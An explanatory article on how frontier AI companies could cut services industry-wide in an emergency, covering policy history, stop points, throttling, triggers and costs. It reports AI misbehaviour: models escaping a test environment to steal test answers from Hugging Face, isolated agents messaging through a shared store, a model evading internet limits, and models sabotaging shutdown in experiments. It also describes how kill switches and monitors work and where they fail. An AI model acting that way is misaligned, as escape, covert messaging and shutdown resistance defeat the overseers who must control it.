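# Cutting Back Frontier AI Services Across the Industry in an Emergency: How It Would Work and Who May Order It

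## What an industry-wide cut in AI services is, and how it came to be debated

In an industry-wide cut in AI services, all or most of the leading AI companies deliberately and temporarily reduce what customers can do with their systems in response to an emergency, such as a wave of AI-driven break-ins to computer networks that defenders cannot keep up with. The companies might act by agreement or under a government order. No such cut has yet taken place. The idea grew out of a longer and more prominent debate about whether to slow the building of new AI models. Most of what politicians and company heads have said about "pausing AI" concerns those new models and does not address what should happen to the ones people already use.

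### The terms

A frontier AI company builds or runs AI models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the American companies usually named. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks, a definition too loose for a law. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, instead sets thresholds for training cost and revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore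 not cover a company with a very powerful model but few sales.

A model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training sets those numbers, usually over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or carry out a task. Every question a user types into ChatGPT starts inference in a data centre, and because OpenAI controls access to the model there, it can slow, restrict or refuse the answer.

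Developers of open-weight models have no such control, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Chinese open-weight models were already closing the gap with the leading American ones in the summer of 2026. A cut that reached every frontier company could therefore still leave capable open-weight models in use.

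Service curtailment, or a "cut", covers a range of measures. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act want developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" AI systems down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems* (2026). These three measures run roughly from least to most severe. Throttling limits how much inference a user, product or model may receive in a given time. A programmer who normally sends an AI assistant a hundred requests an hour might be limited to ten.

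A company can also remove one feature and leave the rest of the service running. Chinese companies do this during the *gaokao*, the national university entrance exam. In 2025, pupils who sent a photo of an exam question to Yuanbao, the technology company Tencent's assistant, got a stock reply that the function was unavailable during exam hours (Sing Tao Headline, *国产AI高考期间 或禁用「拍题答疑」功能*, 2026), but Yuanbao's other features still worked.

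A suspension makes a whole model or product unavailable to customers for a time. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. A full shutdown goes further and stops every running copy, including those the company's own staff use for work such as coding.

A development pause is a halt to training or improving new models. Its everyday effect is hard to notice because existing chatbots keep working as before and only the next version is delayed.

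### Services or development, one company or all

Harm can start in an AI company's services or in its development work, and the two call for different remedies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was an unreleased research system, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Cutting off OpenAI's customers would not have prevented the breach, because the models were running inside the company. OpenAI deactivated the research system, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. The Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after the disclosure, might not cover a similar breach because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it applies to systems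 offered to third parties and excludes incidents that arise in structured testing.

Conversely, if criminals are misusing a model that is already on sale, halting the training of its successor does not stop them.

Release falls between training and service, because a company or a government can hold back a finished model while every existing product keeps running. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after US officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Customers kept their existing products during the delay.

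Cuts also differ in how many companies take part. If one company suspends its service alone, its customers, including any dangerous ones, can switch to a rival's. That company bears the whole loss of revenue, and the public gains little protection if the rival's model can do the same harm. If all the companies cut service at once, customers can turn only to open-weight models, but somebody has to arrange the cut among competitors or impose it on all of them. The table, which covers only services, sorts cuts by whether one company or many act, and whether they do so voluntarily or under an order.

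| | One company | All or most frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | A company throttles, narrows or suspends its own service. OpenAI's halt to the rollout of a new model in September 2026 comes close. | Rivals agree to cut at the same time. No known case. |
| **Ordered** | A government instructs one company. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the leading case. | A government instructs every company at once. No known emergency case; the Chinese exam restrictions come nearest. |

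The Chinese restrictions are an example of several competing companies curtailing AI services over the same few hours. Segye Ilbo's *中, 대입시험 기간 AI 문제풀이 기능도 통제* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the main Chinese AI platforms all told the state broadcaster CCTV that they would stay open during the examination of 7 to 10 June but would put special controls on exam-related functions. The blocks on photographing and solving questions were to apply only while candidates were sitting papers. Several platforms had done the same in 2025 to meet regulators' demands. The authorities had a fixed date and one narrow feature to deal with, and the companies had months to prepare. An emergency would offer none of these advantages, so the exam blocks are evidence that a synchronised cut is feasible in a country with a strong regulator, but only weak evidence about a sudden one.

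### From the 2023 letter to the White House accord

The public debate was first about the development of AI. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale technological risks. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. It has since gathered 31,810 signatures.

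The proposed pause thus covered the whole industry, first by agreement and then by order, but only for training. A few days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that the call did not extend to the use of systems already on the market. It also made an early version of an argument that companies would later make themselves. It suggested that the laboratories might well like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The institute answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that.

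OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented on the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it, and no company adopted the pause. In the same week, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of OpenAI's GPT models. That request concerned one company's releases, so it came somewhat closer to calling for a power over services.

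In 2025, the Future of Life Institute ran another campaign, gathering signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. This campaign also did not call for cuts to AI services. It had more than 50,000 early signatories, including five Nobel laureates, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation.

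On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. It had disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and it warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. The Hugging Face disclosure followed on 21 July. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

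The statement's signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the industry may be close to automating AI research, that society may then need the option to buy time, and that pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The statement is about development across the whole frontier and does not mention the services that customers use. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

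Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a count from the day of publication that estimates the share of employees who signed, using staff numbers from LinkedIn: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These shares are small, but senior people were heavily represented. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. A week after publication, the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026).

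The signatories agreed on the text but disagreed a good deal about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* covers their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because a plan is better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, preferred that the laboratories design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the statement downplayed the danger.

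The heads of the companies went further on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models. The means it proposed included outside evaluators, common standards and international talks. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support. Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. None of this concerned cutting existing services.

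President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters in Ireland, referring to the contest with China, although he allowed that some guardrails were possible (Mint, *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*). On 14 September he called the warnings "a hoax". His former AI adviser David Sacks wrote instead that companies frightened by their own unreleased models were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Sacks was arguing for each company to act alone, and his argument did not address the competitive pressure that the employees had described in July.

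Trump also said in a post that the United States already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. The claim had some basis, since his administration had by then forced one company to withdraw two models from its customers. He rejected a slower pace of development for the industry as a whole, but nobody had proposed a joint cut in services to him.

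The compromise was a voluntary accord, signed on 29 September by Trump and the heads or founders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Its four measures are internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. They do not include a joint pause or cut. The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). That day Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A week earlier the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

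The companies returned to the subject on 30 November, when Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, and OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, summed up the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". That description fits the US federal government better than the world as a whole, because the European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

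Officials and the accord's signatories met again on 3 December and set dates for controls and audits, the last of them 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The milestones do not include a joint reduction of service. The Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of systems in use, was still in committee in late November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the form of any AI legislation remains unclear (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the record contains stops at single companies, some voluntary and some under government pressure, but no industry-wide emergency cut of frontier AI services.

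## How AI services are turned down, and where the controls are

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to reorder stock. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls an AI model to plan and carry out a task with little human involvement. The wholesaler's agent runs on a rented server. It sends a message ("item 41 is down to 12 boxes, what next?") to the developer's application programming interface (API), the online entry point through which other companies' software reaches the model. The message includes a key, in effect a long password, that identifies the wholesaler's account. The API checks the key and whether the account has used up its allowance, and may screen the message for dangerous content. It then passes the message to one of many servers that hold a copy of the model. Chips in that server, powered by the data centre's supply, compute the answer one token (a word or part of a word)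 at a time. Providers measure and bill usage in tokens.

The model replies with text saying to order 200 boxes from a certain supplier, but no order has been placed yet. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Likewise, the wholesaler's program places the order with its own login, then sends the result to the model and requests the next step. A long task may take hundreds of these round trips. To stop the agent, someone has to interrupt this loop, and different companies control different parts of it.

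### Six places to break the loop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, writes about halting AI systems already in operation rather than pausing development, and mostly considers one system at a time. The article lists at least six places where someone can halt a running agent.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there achieves | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
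| The model's output | The model's developer | No new text or instructions | Instructions that the model has already issued |
| The program's links to tools and other services | The customer who deploys the agent | The agent loses that tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | The customer or its cloud company | This copy of the program ends | The model, for everyone else who uses it; the program too, if someone restarts it elsewhere |
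| The servers that run the model | The model's developer | The model answers no requests | The program, with its latest tool calls still under way |
| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | No access to the processors | Chips already installed, because export controls govern buying them and not using them |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | The equipment goes dark | Everything the agent has set in motion on other machines |

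The developer's own controls matter most for a cut in services, because one company can use them on all its direct customers at once. The tool links and the program's server belong to the customers, and a large provider has far too many customers to instruct one by one. But the tool links and the server are the only places where anyone can catch an instruction that the model has already issued.

Controls on chips and power are less selective. Cutting the electricity stops every job on the machine, harmless or not, and according to Perez it may also corrupt the logs that investigators need afterwards. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation, but no law yet requires them.

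Perez does not present the list as complete or as a shutdown sequence. The Hugging Face break-in revealed another place for a control. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they communicated through a shared store of software components that was supposed to be read-only. Closing that channel would have separated the agents without stopping any of them.

A stop at any of these places does not undo actions the agent has already completed. If the wholesaler's agent placed its order a minute before the stop, the supplier has the order and will still ship the boxes. Messages, payments, calendar entries and changed database records also remain, because they are in other systems that no longer depend on the agent. Reversing these actions takes separate work, such as cancelling the order or restoring a backup, and some cannot be reversed. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases,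 an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which come back only over several days.

The controls also have to work without the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Those situations were artificial, and a benchmark built from realistic, harmless scenarios found resistance to shutdown of roughly 16%. Outside the laboratory, one agent made the opposite mistake when a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's. It shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator privileges. A dependable shutdown control is therefore ordinary software outside the model that revokes a key or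 closes a connection, and it has to verify who is giving the order.

### From slower answers to no answers

A developer can take a range of measures within its own interface and servers, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require it to keep several of them ready. Some measures need much more preparation than others.

Rate limits are the mildest control. The interface already counts each account's usage, so the provider only has to lower a number, and the new limit can take effect within seconds or minutes. The provider must be able to set limits separately for each product and type of user, and it should have tested them at much lower levels than usual. A rate limit reduces volume regardless of content, so someone who needs only a few answers to plan an attack may never reach it.

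Closing new sign-ups is just as quick but saves little computing capacity on the first day, because existing customers carry on. According to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July 2026, days after releasing its Kimi K3 model, because demand had come close to the limits of its computing capacity within 48 hours. It left existing subscribers alone and promised to reopen in batches. In an emergency, the same measure would keep attackers from opening new accounts after the provider had closed their old ones. It would not have worked for long at Moonshot, because the company planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, which would have let attackers run the model without an account.

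Disabling a single capability is fast if engineers have built a separate switch for it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused inference with its frontier models in its own research clusters for runs that could execute code. The equivalent for customers would be to leave the chatbot on but remove its ability to run programs. It is harder to remove something the model knows, such as how to find flaws in software. The developer must first train and test a classifier, a second AI system that sorts requests by subject. When the US government objected to a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, access returned only after eighteen days, by which time Anthropic had trained a classifier to block that method.

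From Fable 5's first day, its provider had also routed some requests to a weaker model. Perez describes how classifiers picked out those that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. A provider can use the same routing to move all users to an older model, but that model must already be running on enough servers. If it is not, the provider has to clear machines and load it, which could take hours. Customers' software may also break, because a program tuned to one model's answers can mishandle another's.

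Suspending a model is technically simple, but suspending it only for specific users is harder. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered only foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. It had 90 minutes to act, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Companies can also suspend staff access quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model built for long tasks when it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring and giving users more control.

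The most severe step is to stop all inference, on every model and for every user, including the company's own staff. To do this, the company needs a complete list of what is running and where, and a way to send the stop command that does not rely on AI. A company whose engineers do much of their work through these models could easily overlook the second requirement.

### OpenAI's central halt system

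OpenAI has published the most detailed account of such a mechanism, though it built it for research workloads, such as training runs, evaluations and data processing, and not for customers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI repeated the figure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), again for research workloads, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported.

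According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), Control Room gives each job a unique number when a researcher starts it. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To end the job, a monitoring system or a researcher tells Control Room to mark the number as terminated, and the engine then refuses the job's requests. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine handles so many requests that it stores recent permissions for a short time, and it may briefly act on one that is out of date. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

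OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because research code is scattered and changes constantly, while nearly all model output passes through a few uniform pieces of software. The stop therefore does not depend on the job's code. The job may keep running afterward, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains, but it gets no more output from the model. This is a stop at the model's end of the loop, so, as Perez describes, it does not end the program or undo what the program has already done.

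The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop the job. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Control Room removes the technical part of that delay but does less to resolve the staff's confusion.

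OpenAI serves its customers from separate infrastructure. Raj reports that this is more centralised than the research side and already has its own tools for taking models down, but the 35-second figure does not cover it. It would also be risky to copy Control Room's practice of having the inference engines refuse all requests if Control Room itself fails. In research, such a failure loses some computing time, but in a public service with more than a billion users it would cause a worldwide outage.

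### What the Chinese shortage showed about throttling

The best evidence on turning down services for paying customers comes from companies that were short of chips. In spring 2026, demand for AI in China exceeded the supply of computing power. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported in April that the main model developers and cloud companies were throttling services, rationing access and raising prices. ByteDance, Tencent Cloud and Baidu imposed periodic quotas on heavy users of their cloud services. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package and kept only a premium one, which often sold out. ByteDance had already switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to save computing power.

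Zhipu, another developer, cut sales of its coding subscription in January to 20% of their earlier level. It gave priority to existing subscribers after traffic had grown fivefold, much of it from programmers in the United States, according to PurePC's *Amerykańscy programiści masowo przechodzą na chiński model GLM-4.7 firmy Zhipu AI*. It raised prices in February and March and gave subscribers refunds in April.

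Higher prices did little to hold down use. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* reports that Zhipu's API prices rose by 83% in the first quarter while calls still more than quadrupled. Tencent Cloud raised the price of core models by more than 430% in March. Price rises may have slowed the growth in demand, but they don't set the level of use directly, as a quota does, so a provider that must reach a given level by a given hour cannot rely on them.

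Quotas affected agents most. Zhipu's chief executive said agents such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, need tens or hundreds of times more tokens per task than ordinary use requires, so a token limit that a person chatting would hardly notice can stop an agent within minutes. Such limits would be useful in an emergency involving large numbers of agents, but much less useful against a careful attacker who sends few requests.

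Many competing companies reduced their services in the same few months, but each acted for its own commercial reasons, without coordination. They also had time to adjust. Where demand overwhelmed the servers, customers got an outage instead of an orderly reduction. DeepSeek's service failed for nearly twelve hours in late March.

### Halving inference in an hour

A sudden stop can itself do damage. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators do in a fixed order because an abrupt halt may release heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control. With AI agents, the danger is that a sudden stop leaves work half-finished.

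In this invented example, a provider uses 1,000 units of computing capacity for inference. Short chat requests take 400 units, and 60,000 agents take the other 600. Each agent's task lasts four hours, and tasks start at an even rate, so 15,000 finish and 15,000 begin every hour. At any moment, one agent in twenty is between two actions that belong together, such as paying a supplier and recording the payment. The provider must cut its use to 500 units within an hour. It uses rate limits to halve chat at once, to 200 units, so it must also halve the number of agents, to 30,000.

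In an immediate stop, the provider picks 30,000 agents at random and refuses all their further requests. In a staged stop, it accepts no new agent tasks and lets the running ones continue. By the end of the hour, 15,000 tasks have finished. In the last few minutes, the provider signals the programs behind the 15,000 newest tasks to finish their current action, save their progress and pause. One program in ten ignores the signal, and the provider cuts it off.

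| Invented example | Immediate stop | Staged stop |
|---|---|---|
| Use reaches 500 units | Within about a minute | At the end of the hour |
| Average use during the hour | About 500 units | About 725 units |
| Tasks left unfinished | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Work already put into them | 60,000 agent-hours, perhaps lost | 22,500 agent-hours, mostly saved |
| Agents cut off between paired actions | 1,500 | About 75 |
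| New agent tasks accepted | 7,500 | None |

The immediate stop leaves 1,500 customers to check for problems such as a payment that went through without being recorded. The staged stop avoids nearly all of these problems, but it allows 45% more inference during the hour. The extra use matters little if the agents are harmless and the provider is, for example, freeing capacity for hospitals. But if some of the agents are breaking into computer networks, the staged stop lets them continue for up to another hour.

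A provider can cut off suspicious accounts at once and wind down the rest only if it has sorted its customers beforehand and those customers have written their programs to save their work and pause. If refused, a customer's program may also send its requests to a rival provider, unless rivals cut back at about the same time.

### One model, several clouds

A customer may be able to get around a stop without changing models, because developers often sell the same model both directly and through cloud companies. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon and Google. Each seller has its own interface, customer accounts, keys and usage limits, so when a developer refuses requests at its own interface, it does not block requests that arrive through a cloud company. A customer with accounts at both can switch by changing an address and a key in the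 program.

Suspending the model therefore takes a separate stop at each seller, and the suspension is complete only when the slowest seller has finished. If, hypothetically, a developer needs one minute and a cloud company needs two hours, the model remains on sale for two hours. If four developers each sell directly and through the same three cloud companies, seven companies have to close sixteen channels. Each cloud company could close its channels for all four developers together, but the developers' own interfaces would stay open, along with any open-weight copies that customers run themselves.

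## What would count as an emergency, and who would know in time

Even companies that can slow or suspend their models within minutes must learn of an emergency early enough for a cut to help. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for an AI emergency at the scale of a natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. It considers two main causes: someone uses AI to build weapons of mass destruction, or a model escapes its developer's control and gathers resources for itself. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 likewise lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues focus mostly on prevention during development, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes. A cut in services is a response to an emergency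 already under way, and whether it works depends heavily on the cause.

### Four emergencies and how far the cut must reach

If a model acts outside its developer's control, the developer has to stop it everywhere it runs, which can take days. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had shut down all known work on the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July, ten days after the alarm that started its investigation, it found another version still in use, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Rival companies need to stop only if their models may behave in the same way. That was a real possibility in the summer of 2026, because Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. Those failures happened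 in tests before release, so the matching industry-wide response would be to suspend such tests, which would leave customers' services running.

Mass misuse, such as thousands of AI-assisted break-ins by criminals, calls for a wider cut. If one model is far better than the rest at the criminals' task, suspending it may be enough. Otherwise the criminals can switch models, so every company with a comparable one has to take part. Investigators may not know which model is involved. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could not tell whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. Only an industry-wide cut would have been sure to reach an unidentified commercial model used by a customer, and it would have done nothing about an open-weight one.

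Such a cut also takes tools away from defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A general suspension would leave all defenders without commercial frontier models at once, and many would have no open-weight model ready.

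The strongest case for an industry-wide cut is a weakness that several companies' models share, such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards on all of them. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the company objected that other public models had comparable capabilities, as Perez recounts. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing its models alone gave little protection. The weakness can also be in software the companies share. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product for storing software components. In such a case, any cut needs to last only until the companies have installed a fix.

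Cutting services helps least when a model has been stolen. The thief runs a copy on other machines, so suspending the original affects only paying customers. The developer may still want a brief suspension to close the route the thief used, but its rivals have no reason to join in. Stopping the copy falls to whoever supplies its computing power.

### What could trigger a cut

A trigger based on harm that has already occurred has the firmest evidence but comes latest. In 2019, US regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, without waiting for the final investigation. So far, AI rules mainly use actual harm to trigger reporting deadlines. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues.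 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, and they do not require it to stop anything.

Acting when harm is imminent saves time but requires someone to judge ambiguous signs. California already requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Ordering a cut would require stronger evidence than filing a report, because a mistake would disrupt millions of users rather than waste a few hours of an official's time.

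Testing can show that a model has a dangerous capability before anyone has tried to cause harm. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can lead to limits on further development or release. These lines apply to one developer's model at a time, and proposals to pause development when a model reaches agreed test results work in much the same way.

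The June order against Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a service already on sale. The government cited a demonstrated way around Fable 5's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez separates the question of what evidence is enough to justify a stop from the question of whose judgement of that evidence counts. A test result doesn't settle either question. It shows what a model can do, which is a good reason to delay a release but a weaker one for cutting off existing users at 90 minutes' notice.

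### A circuit breaker for AI

The remaining kind of trigger is a preset threshold that sets off a response automatically. US stock exchanges introduced one after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% limits do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

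As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the index reached the 7% limit on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On the 16th it did so within seconds of the opening. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index ended the day down about 12%. The halt gave people time to think but did not reverse the fall. No official had to take responsibility for stopping the market, and because all the exchanges stopped together, none lost business to a rival.

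Poorly chosen thresholds can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading when the market moved 5% and ended it for the day at 7%. Share prices fell to both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Many observers blamed the narrow gap between the thresholds, which encouraged investors to sell before the market closed.

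AI has no equivalent of the S&P 500, which anyone can watch and which is set by millions of independent trades. One possible emergency trigger is the share of requests that companies' misuse filters flag. But each company has its own filter, and retraining it would change the number overnight. Careful attackers would stay below the threshold, while a hostile group could flood the services with suspicious requests to force a shutdown. The number of confirmed AI-assisted break-ins would be harder to fake, but investigators often need days to confirm one.

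Events that should never happen are more promising triggers. Examples include a sealed test environment connecting to the internet, or agents exchanging messages after engineers have isolated them from one another. Because the normal count is zero, a company could stop the workload concerned after a single event. An industry-wide rule might start a brief general cutback once, say, three companies had confirmed serious breaches within 24 hours. That would still depend on companies reporting breaches even though doing so would cost them revenue.

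OpenAI has adopted a partly automatic rule for its research work. Its monitoring system pages staff about the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A written time limit evidently does not guarantee that staff will act in time. OpenAI published this rule in August 2026, but its staff took about two and a half hours to end the September run that had reached an outside chatbot.

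### When a cut is worth its cost

Whoever sets a trigger or makes the decision by hand has to weigh the harm against the cost of the cut. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm if nobody acts, *H* the size of that harm, *s* the share of it that a cut would prevent, and *C* the cost of the cut. A cut is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

In an invented example, officials fear a wave of AI-driven attacks on banks and hospitals that would do $100 billion of damage. Suspending all frontier services for a day would prevent 40% of that damage and cost $2 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the probability of the attacks is above 2 ÷ (100 × 0.4), which is 5%.

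| Estimate of *p* (invented) | Expected harm prevented | Cost of the cut | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| 2% | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 5% | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $4 billion | $2 billion | +$2 billion |
| 20% | $8 billion | $2 billion | +$6 billion |

The officials may misjudge the cost by a factor of two, which would move the threshold to 2.5% or 10%. Their estimates of *p* could easily differ by a factor of forty, as the top and bottom rows do, because they have no record of similar events. The uncertainty about *p* therefore matters far more than the uncertainty about cost.

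By the same formula, an industry-wide cut can be worthwhile at a lower *p* than a cut by one company. Suppose one company cuts alone, most attackers move to a rival, and the cut prevents only 5% of the harm at a cost of $0.5 billion. This cut is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%, twice the threshold for the industry-wide cut, even though it costs a quarter as much.

Now suppose that two equally credible teams estimate *p* at 0.5% and 20%. The average is 10.25%, so an immediate cut has an expected net benefit of $2.1 billion. If an hour's investigation could show which team is right, officials would have an even chance of avoiding a needless cut. The expected benefit of waiting is $3 billion minus $4 billion × *d*, where *d* is the share of the preventable harm that occurs during the hour. Waiting is better if *d* is below 22.5%. Officials should therefore investigate first when the danger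 is slow, but cut first and investigate while services are down if much of the damage could happen within the hour.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test of detection

The Hugging Face break-in shows how badly a company can misjudge such a danger even when the evidence is in its own logs. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory in May, and around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a scan of the research network. The staff on call traced the scan to a cybersecurity test, found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test did not have to stop.

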